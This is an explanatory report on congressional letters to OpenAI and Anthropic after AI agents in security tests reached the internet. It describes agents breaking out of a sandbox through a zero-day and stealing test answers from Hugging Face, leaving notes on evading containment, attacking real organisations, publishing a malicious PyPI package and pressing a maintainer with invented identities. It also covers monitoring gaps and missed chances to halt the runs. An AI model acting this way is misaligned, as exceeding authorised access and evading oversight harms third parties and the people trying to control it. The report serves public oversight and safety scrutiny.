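# The August 2026 letters from House Democrats to OpenAI and Anthropic on AI agent containment

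## The incidents that prompted the letters

On 10 August 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to the artificial intelligence (AI) companies OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The signers asked each company to publish its logs, the record of what those systems had done, and to answer numbered questions by 24 August. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released both letters the same day.

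Most of what the public knew by then came from disclosures between 16 July and 5 August, nearly all by the companies and testers involved.

### How companies test a model's hacking ability

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human supervision. Given a computer and a goal, it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers run tests called evaluations on these models, often before release, to learn what the models can do and how they behave. A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can hack.

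Many cybersecurity evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agent gets a fictional scenario, is told that a secret (the "flag") is on another machine in the network, and has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it can find. Other evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. OpenAI was running one of these benchmarks, *ExploitGym* (2026), when its agents escaped. It contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system.

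Models sold to the public are trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate filters, which the companies call classifiers, block dangerous activity. Testers who leave these safeguards on learn how often a model refuses, but much less about what it could do for an attacker who got around the refusals. They therefore weaken the safeguards, to varying degrees. OpenAI spoke of "reduced cyber refusals", while Anthropic removed its filters and its usual misuse monitoring but kept each model's safety training.

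Because the model being tested has weakened safeguards and an instruction to hack something, testers put it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, described the sandbox as walled off from the internet and the real world. Containment is the wider aim of keeping an agent within the systems and network access that its operators have given it. Anthropic said that testing without the usual safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

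### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of the live systems behind its service. The intruder had used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, which let it run its own code on a Hugging Face machine. From there it collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials belonging to the company's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

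The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, and concluded from its investigation that an autonomous agent had run the whole intrusion. It did not know whose model was behind the agent. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. It later emerged that the attacking models had been running with their own filters turned down.

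Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that the models were its own. Its staff had been running ExploitGym in a sandbox whose only channel to the outside was an internally hosted program that fetched software packages for the agents. The agents found a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in that program and exploited it to gain wider privileges. They then moved across OpenAI's research machines until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, using stolen credentials and further zero-days, and took solutions from its production database. OpenAI later identified the flawed program as JFrog's Artifactory.

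Two people familiar with the investigation put the attempted breakout at around 9 July, and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf dated the intrusion there from 11 to 13 July (Reuters, *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July. The accounts are consistent if Forlini's date marks the breakout and Wolf's dates mark the intrusion at Hugging Face. Casar and his colleagues wrote that the agent spent "more than four days loose on the internet", a figure they took from Politico. That figure fits these dates only if the count starts with the breakout.

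OpenAI was vague about which models had taken part. It first described them as "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July it added that the pre-release model was a research prototype, never intended for release, which it had since deactivated. When Forlini asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, he repeated that the company had mentioned two models out of a combination. As of 10 August, it was still unclear whether a third model had taken part.

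On 28 July, the incident was also linked to Modal Labs, which rents out computing infrastructure on which customers run code. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agent had used a Modal customer's sandboxes. The customer had put an access point online that let anyone run code there without logging in. Hugging Face described this as the launchpad for the main attack. Bubna said Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way", and Hugging Face amended its report to say the same. In their letter to OpenAI, the House Democrats wrote that the agent had "targeted a second AI company". That is broader than what Bubna confirmed, which was that the agent exploited one customer's unprotected code hosted on Modal's machines.

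In an update the same day, OpenAI gave a wider count without naming anyone. It said that during the Hugging Face incident, its models had found and used exposed credentials for four accounts on four outside services. The models used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts" that models had accessed during other evaluations, but said nothing more about them.

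According to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*, Casar responded to the Modal news on 29 July by calling for public hearings with the heads of the big AI companies, and said that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, should answer questions under oath.

OpenAI gave its fullest account a week later, on 5 August, in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two OpenAI staff said in the talk that agents had already breached an internal system in May and had been trading notes since then. No written version of the talk existed, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI still planned to publish one but would not give a date. When the letters went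 out, the public record on the most serious case consisted of a blog post with updates, Hugging Face's own reports, and press coverage of the talk.

### The connection left open at Irregular

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July its staff began searching the records of 141,006 past evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. They stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

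All three incidents were traced to Irregular, an outside firm that built and helped run some of the evaluations. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines did have internet access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither firm noticed until the July review.

Anthropic considered the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious. The fictional company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website's domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

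In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry Python programmers use to install code. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

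The third model was an unreleased internal research model at Anthropic. When it could not reach its assigned target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application through well-known weaknesses. It stopped on its own after concluding that the system was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had carried on in the first incident.

Anthropic did not name the victims. By 30 July it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

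Irregular also tested models for OpenAI. In a post of 4 August, separate from its Hugging Face statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had notified it on 29 July of a similar mistake, in which the environment for a capture-the-flag test was online. The fictional target's name again matched a real domain. The model broke into the website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified the site in its own case, so outsiders could not tell whether both companies' models had attacked the same one.

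Meta followed with its own disclosure on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One source said that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026). Casar's office did not send Meta a letter on 10 August.

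### The British tests, with the internet on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters. The agents' assignment was to attack only a cyber range, which is a simulated network.

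AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed on 4 August that agents had gone beyond their limits and taken action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions listed. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers develop code together. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

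OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions. In the first, it reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside providers. In the second, it exposed a server to the public internet. The server carried attack code meant for the simulated network, but the set-up did not work.

AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They shut the tests down within about an hour. The institute found no harm, but acknowledged that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

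### Breaking out and finding the connection open

Based on the accounts public by 10 August, one of the five cases fits the description of an AI escaping, though the press often described all five that way.

| Case | Where the test ran | Internet access the testers intended | How the agents got online |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | OpenAI's own sandbox | Package downloads only, through an internal program | Exploited a zero-day in that program |
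| Claude models, three organisations | Irregular's environment | None | Used a connection open by mistake |
| OpenAI model, one website | Irregular's environment | None | Used a connection open by mistake |
| Meta model, one company | Irregular's environment | None | Used a connection open by mistake |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI tests | AISI's research environment | Live access | Used the access AISI had given them |

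A spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters that the Meta case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Anthropic similarly distinguished its case from OpenAI's, saying that OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability to get out, while Claude had gone through an open path. AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox.

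Irregular and Anthropic both had something to gain from blaming a configuration error, which sounds less alarming than an escape, and Anthropic was also comparing itself favourably with a rival. No independent reviewer had yet reported on any of the cases. OpenAI had engaged two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, while Anthropic and AISI were still discussing reviews with METR. Even so, three competing companies gave the same explanation for what happened at Irregular, and one of them, OpenAI, had already admitted a real breakout elsewhere.

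The distinction concerns only how the agents got online, but in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases they then entered systems without the owners' permission. It also doesn't excuse anyone. A breakout through an unknown flaw raises the question of whether a developer can build a sandbox that will hold its best models, and an open connection raises the more embarrassing question of whether anybody checked. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that keeping test models offline is a matter of "basic control measures". Anthropic acknowledged that testing every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

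On 10 August, Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) described agents from both companies as having "broken out of their environments", although the agency had distinguished between the two kinds of case five days earlier. The letters are inconsistent about this distinction. In the letter to Anthropic, also from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the signers correctly stated that a misunderstanding had left the test environment online and that the models had exploited no unknown flaw.

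The House Democrats described OpenAI's case at Irregular less carefully, attributing the internet access to "a misconfiguration and the model's ability to exploit a security vulnerability". According to OpenAI, the misconfiguration alone put the model online, and the vulnerability was in the website it attacked afterwards. Neither letter mentions that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access.

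The signers asked OpenAI how many times its models had obtained internet access from a test environment "without authorization". A breakout plainly counts, but OpenAI could read the question as either including or excluding an agent that used a connection left open by mistake.

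## Who signed the letters and what each one asked

One letter went to OpenAI's Sam Altman and the other to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In each, the signers summarise what the company has disclosed, then ask it to "publicly release the logs regarding the incident" and answer a numbered list of questions by 24 August. They wrote that OpenAI had failed to notice an intrusion for several days, and that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations without the company noticing for months.

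In both letters, the signers also said they wanted Congress to hold oversight hearings, conduct a full investigation that would cover each company's "culpability", and establish federal guardrails against a repeat. Altman and Amodei could not grant these requests, and neither could the signers, who were in the House minority and had no power to call a hearing or compel an answer.

### The signers

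Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the letter to OpenAI. All 22 signers of the letter to Anthropic were among them.

Seven members signed only the OpenAI letter: Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania, Paul Tonko of New York, George Whitesides and Nanette Barragán of California, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, Angie Craig of Minnesota and Val Hoyle of Oregon. Casar's office gave no reason for the difference when it released the letters. A missing name may mean only that a member's staff did not reply in time.

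Published counts of the signers differ. Reuters gave the correct figures of 29 and 22 but did not mention the overlap. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* added them up to "51 signatures", which is accurate but easy to mistake for 51 people. Forkast wrongly described the Anthropic signers as "a separate group". The press releases from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026) and *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), give 28 and 21 because they leave out Casar himself. The figure of 19 in MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026) is for a different letter from the same day, in which Casar and others asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings.

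Casar, a former labour organiser from Texas, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the left wing of the House Democrats, and sits on the Committee on Oversight and Accountability. Matsui, who represents the Sacramento area of California, has the more technical brief as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the subcommittee held a hearing on protecting communications networks. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Matsui (2026) named "secure networks people can trust" as one of its two aims.

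Matsui had also worked on AI law with another signer, April McClain Delaney of Maryland. In June 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui, McClain Delaney, Landsman, Carter Urge Senate Leadership to Strike Provision* (2025), the two helped lead a letter against a Senate proposal to deny states federal broadband money unless they accepted a ten-year moratorium on enforcing their own AI laws.

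At least two more signers hold relevant posts. Delia Ramirez of Illinois is the ranking member of the Homeland Security Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). Her post is directly relevant to the questions about reporting software flaws to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body responsible for civilian cyber defence. Jennifer McClellan of Virginia sits with Matsui on the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to a hearing record of the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology.

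### The questions by subject

The signers asked OpenAI 23 numbered questions and Anthropic 17. Many of these have lettered sub-questions, 33 in the OpenAI letter and 28 in the Anthropic letter. Thirteen of the numbered questions appear in both letters, often in nearly the same words, leaving ten that only OpenAI was asked and four that only Anthropic was.

In the table, an internally deployed model is one that a company uses for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes for itself while working out what to do.

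| Subject | OpenAI letter | Anthropic letter | Put to one company only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline, and the data the models took or exposed | 1 | 1 | |
| Which models took part, with what training and tools | 2, 14 | 11 | OpenAI 2 |
| Whether the company also uses those models internally | 3 | 2 | |
| Monitoring, and the chances to stop the agents | 5, 8 | 3, 8 | |
| Earlier warnings, and what the company knew its models could do | 6, 9, 10 | 4 | OpenAI 9, 10 |
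| The outside testing firm | | 5, 6 | Anthropic 5, 6 |
| The models' objectives, instructions and reasoning traces | 12 | 9, 15, 16 | Anthropic 15, 16 |
| Attempts to undermine control of later models | 15 | | OpenAI 15 |
| Other incidents, and how often models crossed their limits | 4, 13, 17, 18 | 10, 13 | OpenAI 4, 17 |
| Previously unknown software flaws the models found | 16 | 12 | |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 11, 22 | | OpenAI 11, 22 |
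| Internal escalation and reports to outsiders | 21 | 14 | |
| Prevention, paused training and forthcoming models | 7, 19, 20 | 7 | OpenAI 19, 20 |
| What the company still does not know | 23 | 17 | |

Some of the questions that appear in both letters differ in detail. Question 8, on monitoring, has four parts for OpenAI and two for Anthropic, because the signers cited press reports about OpenAI's monitoring and asked the company to confirm or explain them. Question 7, on prevention, is longer in Anthropic's letter. The signers asked Amodei, but not Altman, to commit to "continuous disclosure and engagement with Congress". They also asked how Anthropic would catch such incidents as they happen, and what it had changed in its work with testing partners.

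The Anthropic letter looks like an adaptation of the OpenAI letter. In question 13c, the signers asked whether "this forthcoming model" would undergo new safety tests before release, but they had not mentioned any forthcoming Anthropic model, so Anthropic had to guess which one they meant. The phrase makes sense in question 20 of the OpenAI letter, where it refers to a model that OpenAI was reportedly about to show the White House. In a similar small error, the first sentence of the press release about the Anthropic letter has the members "demanding OpenAI disclose additional information".

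### Why some questions went to only one company

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the incidents together although they involved different failures. The signers distinguished between them to some extent, and most of the questions they asked only one company stem from details specific to that company's case.

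The breakout and the agents' movement across OpenAI's own machines prompted questions 4, 9 and 10 to the company. The signers asked approximately how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation, whether OpenAI had known that this model could move to other servers, and when it first learned that its models could get around a sandbox. Anthropic's models had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic also said its evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the signers had less reason to ask it about movement between servers.

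Another four questions concern points that OpenAI had left vague. Question 2 asks for the name and version of every model involved, since OpenAI had named only GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had given more detail, saying that three models were involved and naming two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. It had not named the third, an internal research model, and the signers did not ask it to. Question 17 is about the "few accounts" that OpenAI's models had accessed during other evaluations, which the company had mentioned in half a sentence on 28 July.

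Question 19 concerns Altman's remark, in an interview published the same day on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, that OpenAI had "paused training" after it detected the incident. Forkast took this to mean training on the model involved. The signers asked whether the pause covered all models or only the prototype that OpenAI had deactivated, and, if training had resumed, why the company thought that was safe. Anthropic had announced a halt to its cybersecurity evaluations, but its report of 30 July mentions no pause in training.

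OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release was "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". In question 20, the sharpest of the four, the signers asked whether the forthcoming models came from the same family as the ones that were involved, and whether they shared the same capabilities. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle this, because a closely related model could have the same abilities without having taken part. In the same question, the signers wrote on 10 August that OpenAI would reportedly preview its most powerful model to the White House "as early as this week", but that timing was out of date because the news story they cited was from 26 July.

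Questions 11 and 22 deal with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying models by dangerous capability and setting the safeguards each level needs. OpenAI had itself raised the framework by promising a review under it. The signers also had an older complaint, that OpenAI had released a model in February 2026 without some of the safeguards the framework prescribed. The incidents do not fully explain why Anthropic got no such question, since it has a comparable policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the signers could have asked how its three models ranked under that.

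Question 15 is based on a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. The signers asked for every instance in which a model had tried to undermine OpenAI's control over later models. They cited no similar report about Claude.

Of the four questions for Anthropic alone, 5 and 6 are about Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was online by mistake. The signers asked whether Anthropic had checked that environment, why Irregular had not detected the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped to design or review the firm's logging and monitoring. It is odd that OpenAI did not get these questions too, because it had disclosed on 4 August that one of its models attacked a real website from an Irregular environment with the same fault. The signers described that case in their introduction, but none of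 the 23 questions to OpenAI mentions Irregular, so OpenAI could answer them all without explaining how it had supervised the firm.

Question 15 to Anthropic is about Mythos 5's attempts to get money, which the company mentioned in its account of the malicious PyPI package. To upload the package, Mythos 5 needed an account on the registry, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It could not find a free phone service, so it tried "several different means" of getting money to pay for one. All of them failed, and it eventually found a free email provider it could use. Anthropic did not describe the attempts. The signers asked what they were and how close they came to succeeding.

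In question 16, the signers challenged Anthropic's view that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", asking whether it had any evidence beyond the models' own written reasoning. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. The signers slightly overstated Anthropic's claim, since the company had written "closer to" and conceded that the line between the two kinds of failure is not sharp. OpenAI had offered no comparable defence, and had said that its incident showed a need to strengthen its model's alignment.

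No question in either list names the British AISI tests, although the signers described those tests in both letters. This may be because AISI had run the tests and published its own report.

### Facts, documents and promises

Most of the questions ask for a fact, such as a date, a count, a name, or a yes or no. The value of such an answer depends on who else could check it. Hugging Face has its own record of when the agent entered its systems, so a wrong answer to question 1d would soon be discovered. But question 13 to OpenAI and question 10 to Anthropic ask how many times in the past year an internally deployed model exceeded its authorized limits, and no outsider has a record of that. A company can also lower this count without lying by interpreting "authorized" broadly.

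Anthropic had already published answers to parts of question 1 and half of question 11 in its July report. It said that it identified all three incidents on 24 July, a day after it began its review, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It also said that the models kept their safety training and were not "helpful-only" versions, which are trained without the usual refusals.

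OpenAI had already disclosed less of what the signers asked for. For instance, it had said that its models found other flaws in Artifactory besides the one they used to break out, and that it had reported them to the software's maker. But it had not said how many other flaws the models found, which is the first thing the signers asked in question 16.

The most important documents the letters request are the logs, which they ask for outside the numbered lists. A request for logs is harder to evade than a request for facts, because a company either publishes them or does not, and other people can then check its account against them. But the signers did not define "logs". The term could mean an agent's messages and commands, and an investigator might also want records of network traffic or security alerts. Both letters ask for "the logs regarding the incident", although Anthropic had three incidents.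 In the OpenAI letter, "the incident" most naturally means the Hugging Face attack, which would leave out the case at Irregular.

The signers also asked the companies to publish the logs, and did not offer to receive them in confidence. That gave both companies a respectable reason to withhold them, since the logs of a break-in can contain the victim's credentials and a usable method of attack. Anthropic had already made this argument on 30 July, when it promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the run that produced the PyPI package, but said it could not yet release others because it had to protect the organisations affected. Both companies replied to the letters in August without releasing the logs. Casar (2026) made this his first specific complaint in both his follow-up letter to OpenAI and his letter to Anthropic of the same day.

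The signers made one more request for documents, in question 12d to OpenAI and 9c to Anthropic. They wanted the task prompt and scoring incentives given to the models, along with the models' reasoning traces. Instead of providing the traces, the company could "characterize in detail" what they show. This option makes an answer more likely, but it lets the company summarise the evidence about its own model.

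Question 7 in both letters contains the main requests for a promise. The signers asked each company to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" that nothing like this happens again. They also asked whether it would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself, meaning AI that helps to build more capable successors, before those guardrails were in place. An engineer could hardly give the guarantee honestly, because nobody can rule out every unknown flaw in a sandbox. A company could say yes without meaning much by it, or describe its new precautions without addressing the word "guarantee". The question about self-improving AI is easier to answer plainly because it concerns the company's intentions, but a plain answer could hurt the company. A yes would look reckless after these incidents, and a no would commit it to holding back research while its competitors carried on.

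The signers also began question 7 by asking for facts about the steps each company was taking to prevent a repeat. A company could list those steps and claim to have answered the question without promising anything. The same goes for question 20 to OpenAI, where the signers asked about the forthcoming models' family and capabilities and then, in the sub-question, whether the forthcoming model would undergo any new safety tests before release.

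In a few questions, the signers asked for a judgement. They asked both companies at what point they could have halted the agents, and whether they believed they had now found every unauthorised action by these models, and on what basis. They also asked Anthropic why written reasoning was strong enough evidence for its conclusion. An outsider could assess the reasons behind these answers, but would learn little from a bare yes or no.

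## Whether the agents were watched and when they could have been stopped

Stopping an agent that has gone beyond its limits takes four steps. The system has to record what the agent does, something in the record has to trigger an alert, a person has to understand the alert, and someone with authority has to halt the run. If any step fails, the agent keeps running.

The signers' questions about monitoring touch on all four, from whether anyone was watching the models (question 8 in both letters) to when each company could have halted them (question 5 to OpenAI and question 3 to Anthropic).

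House Democrats wrote in their letter to OpenAI, released by the office of Rep. Greg Casar, that the company had "failed to detect" the incident for several days. However, OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which includes a timeline precise to the minute, shows that staff had noticed agents misbehaving weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and that the tests continued.

### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

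The table gives the main dates in OpenAI's report. The last column shows the number of days from each date to 20 July, when the company found evidence linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Artifactory is the internal program that fetched software packages for the agents.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posted the first entry on an improvised message board in Artifactory | None on record | 69 |
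| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory; around then, an internal team saw the board in use and some disallowed internet access | None on record | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | On-call staff advised against stopping the run | 23 |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of Artifactory | Took the service offline and rebuilt it | 15 |
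| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None on record | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers | None on record | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer | 4 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the evaluation | 1 |

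OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after it made the connection.

A team saw a record of the earliest sign in late May, but OpenAI did not name the team or say whom the team told. Even after the outage in early July, OpenAI wrote, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

On 27 June, a monitoring tool automatically flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

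The first three steps had worked that day, at least in part, and the fourth failed. OpenAI gave no reason for the decision. Probing networks is part of an agent's job in a hacking test, so the responders may have taken an alert about it as a sign that the test was going to plan. But they also knew about the message board, which OpenAI had never meant the agents to have.

This is the clearest answer on record to question 5. The alert came 14 days before agents first took data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have decided to halt the run then, using existing technology. Halting it might only have delayed the attack, though. When OpenAI did interrupt its tests a week later, agents were back on the internet almost as soon as the tests restarted.

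That interruption began with the outage late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI withdrew the agents' credentials, had a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website at most about a day later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

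The responders had treated the problem as a break-in to one server. They closed the holes they had found and restarted the same kind of test with models that had already shown they would look for more. In his follow-up letter, Casar wrote that "evaluations were allowed to continue" after each of the two alerts. That is fair for June but a little too strong for July, because OpenAI's wording implies that testing paused for up to two days.

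The signers could have asked about the outage, which Axios had reported on 6 August from the Black Hat talk, along with the internal investigation that followed. Question 1 to OpenAI instead begins with the moment "the agent" started "the test". That wording implies a single agent and a single test, so OpenAI could answer the question in full without mentioning May or June.

OpenAI's report lists no alerts between the restart on 7 July and the alert on 19 July. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place within those 12 days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the monitoring as inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

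### Five and a half hours on 19 July

Reuters reported in July that OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish what made them look. According to OpenAI's report, they looked because the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Nobody yet suspected a link to Hugging Face.

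By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the store where OpenAI keeps them. Some were credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, though OpenAI did not report that the agents used those. By 15:59, the agents controlled one of the underlying machines. At 17:34, an agent solved its assigned challenge. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

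All four steps worked on 19 July, but they were slow compared with the agents. OpenAI has since said it is building tools to find and halt evaluations by type, so that responders can stop them "quickly and conclusively". That suggests responders had no such tools in July, and that part of the delay was technical. The report does not divide the five and a half hours between understanding the alert and acting on it.

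The signers asked when OpenAI had "fully" stopped the agent, and the report gives several possible dates. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work of the whole family of research models, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model most responsible for the attack.

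The length of the failure also depends on where the count begins. Reuters' sources said in July that at least a week passed between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its agent was responsible. The interval is 55 days if counted from the first internet access through Artifactory. OpenAI had that long after the first breach of its internet controls to find out what its agents could do, before it learned this from an attack on another company. The figure does not mean that agents were on the internet for all 55 days.

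The public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions made in May and June. METR (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour without taking payment from OpenAI, but concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, or the earlier incidents in training, and therefore did not examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

OpenAI's list may also be incomplete. In a 9 September letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the agents tried to evade safeguards and monitoring more extensively than OpenAI had disclosed. If he is right, there may have been other chances to notice them.

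### What OpenAI knew beforehand

In question 9, the signers asked whether OpenAI had known that "this model" could move to other servers. By 27 June, responders knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using one server as a stepping stone. The research model behind most of the later attack had helped break into Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI did not say whether the responders knew which model was involved. The signers also asked what OpenAI had done to strengthen monitoring once it knew. The fixes it described for 5 and 6 July restricted what agents could do in Artifactory, and none concerned monitoring.

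The answer to Question 10, about when OpenAI "first" learned that its models could get around a sandbox, depends on who counts as OpenAI. One team saw disallowed internet access in late May. On-call responders saw agents moving through the network in late June. The leaders in charge of incident response understood less than their own staff until well into July. Headlines such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) are accurate, but they don't distinguish between these groups, and the failure was largely that knowledge was split among them.

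OpenAI also had a precedent for stopping. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw failures that its pre-release tests had not caught. It restored limited access after adding, among other things, monitoring of entire runs. The people responsible for that model had evidently treated unexpected behaviour as a reason to stop. It is harder to decide when to stop a hacking test, because much of the behaviour looks alarming even when nothing is wrong.

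The signers asked both companies whether anyone, inside or outside the company, had warned of such an incident (question 6 to OpenAI and question 4 to Anthropic). The late-May observation comes close to an internal warning. A commenter under the forum post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* claimed that they and several former staff members had told both companies their security for testing such agents was insufficient. The commenter also recalled pressing someone from Anthropic in 2023 about its lack of air-gapped networks, which are physically disconnected from the internet. These claims come from a single commenter, and neither company's reports confirm or refute them.

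OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but did not say which signals or what response. Reuters' sources explained the missed signals more generally, saying that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, at high speed, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. That could explain why nobody saw the attack between 8 and 13 July, but it is a weaker explanation for 27 June, when people had looked at the right activity and identified it.

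### The reports of missing and disconnected monitoring

Two sub-questions in question 8 to OpenAI repeat claims from the press. The signers wrote that models under evaluation reportedly ran on a separate system that was "not monitored by default", and asked whether this was accurate. They gave no source for the claim.

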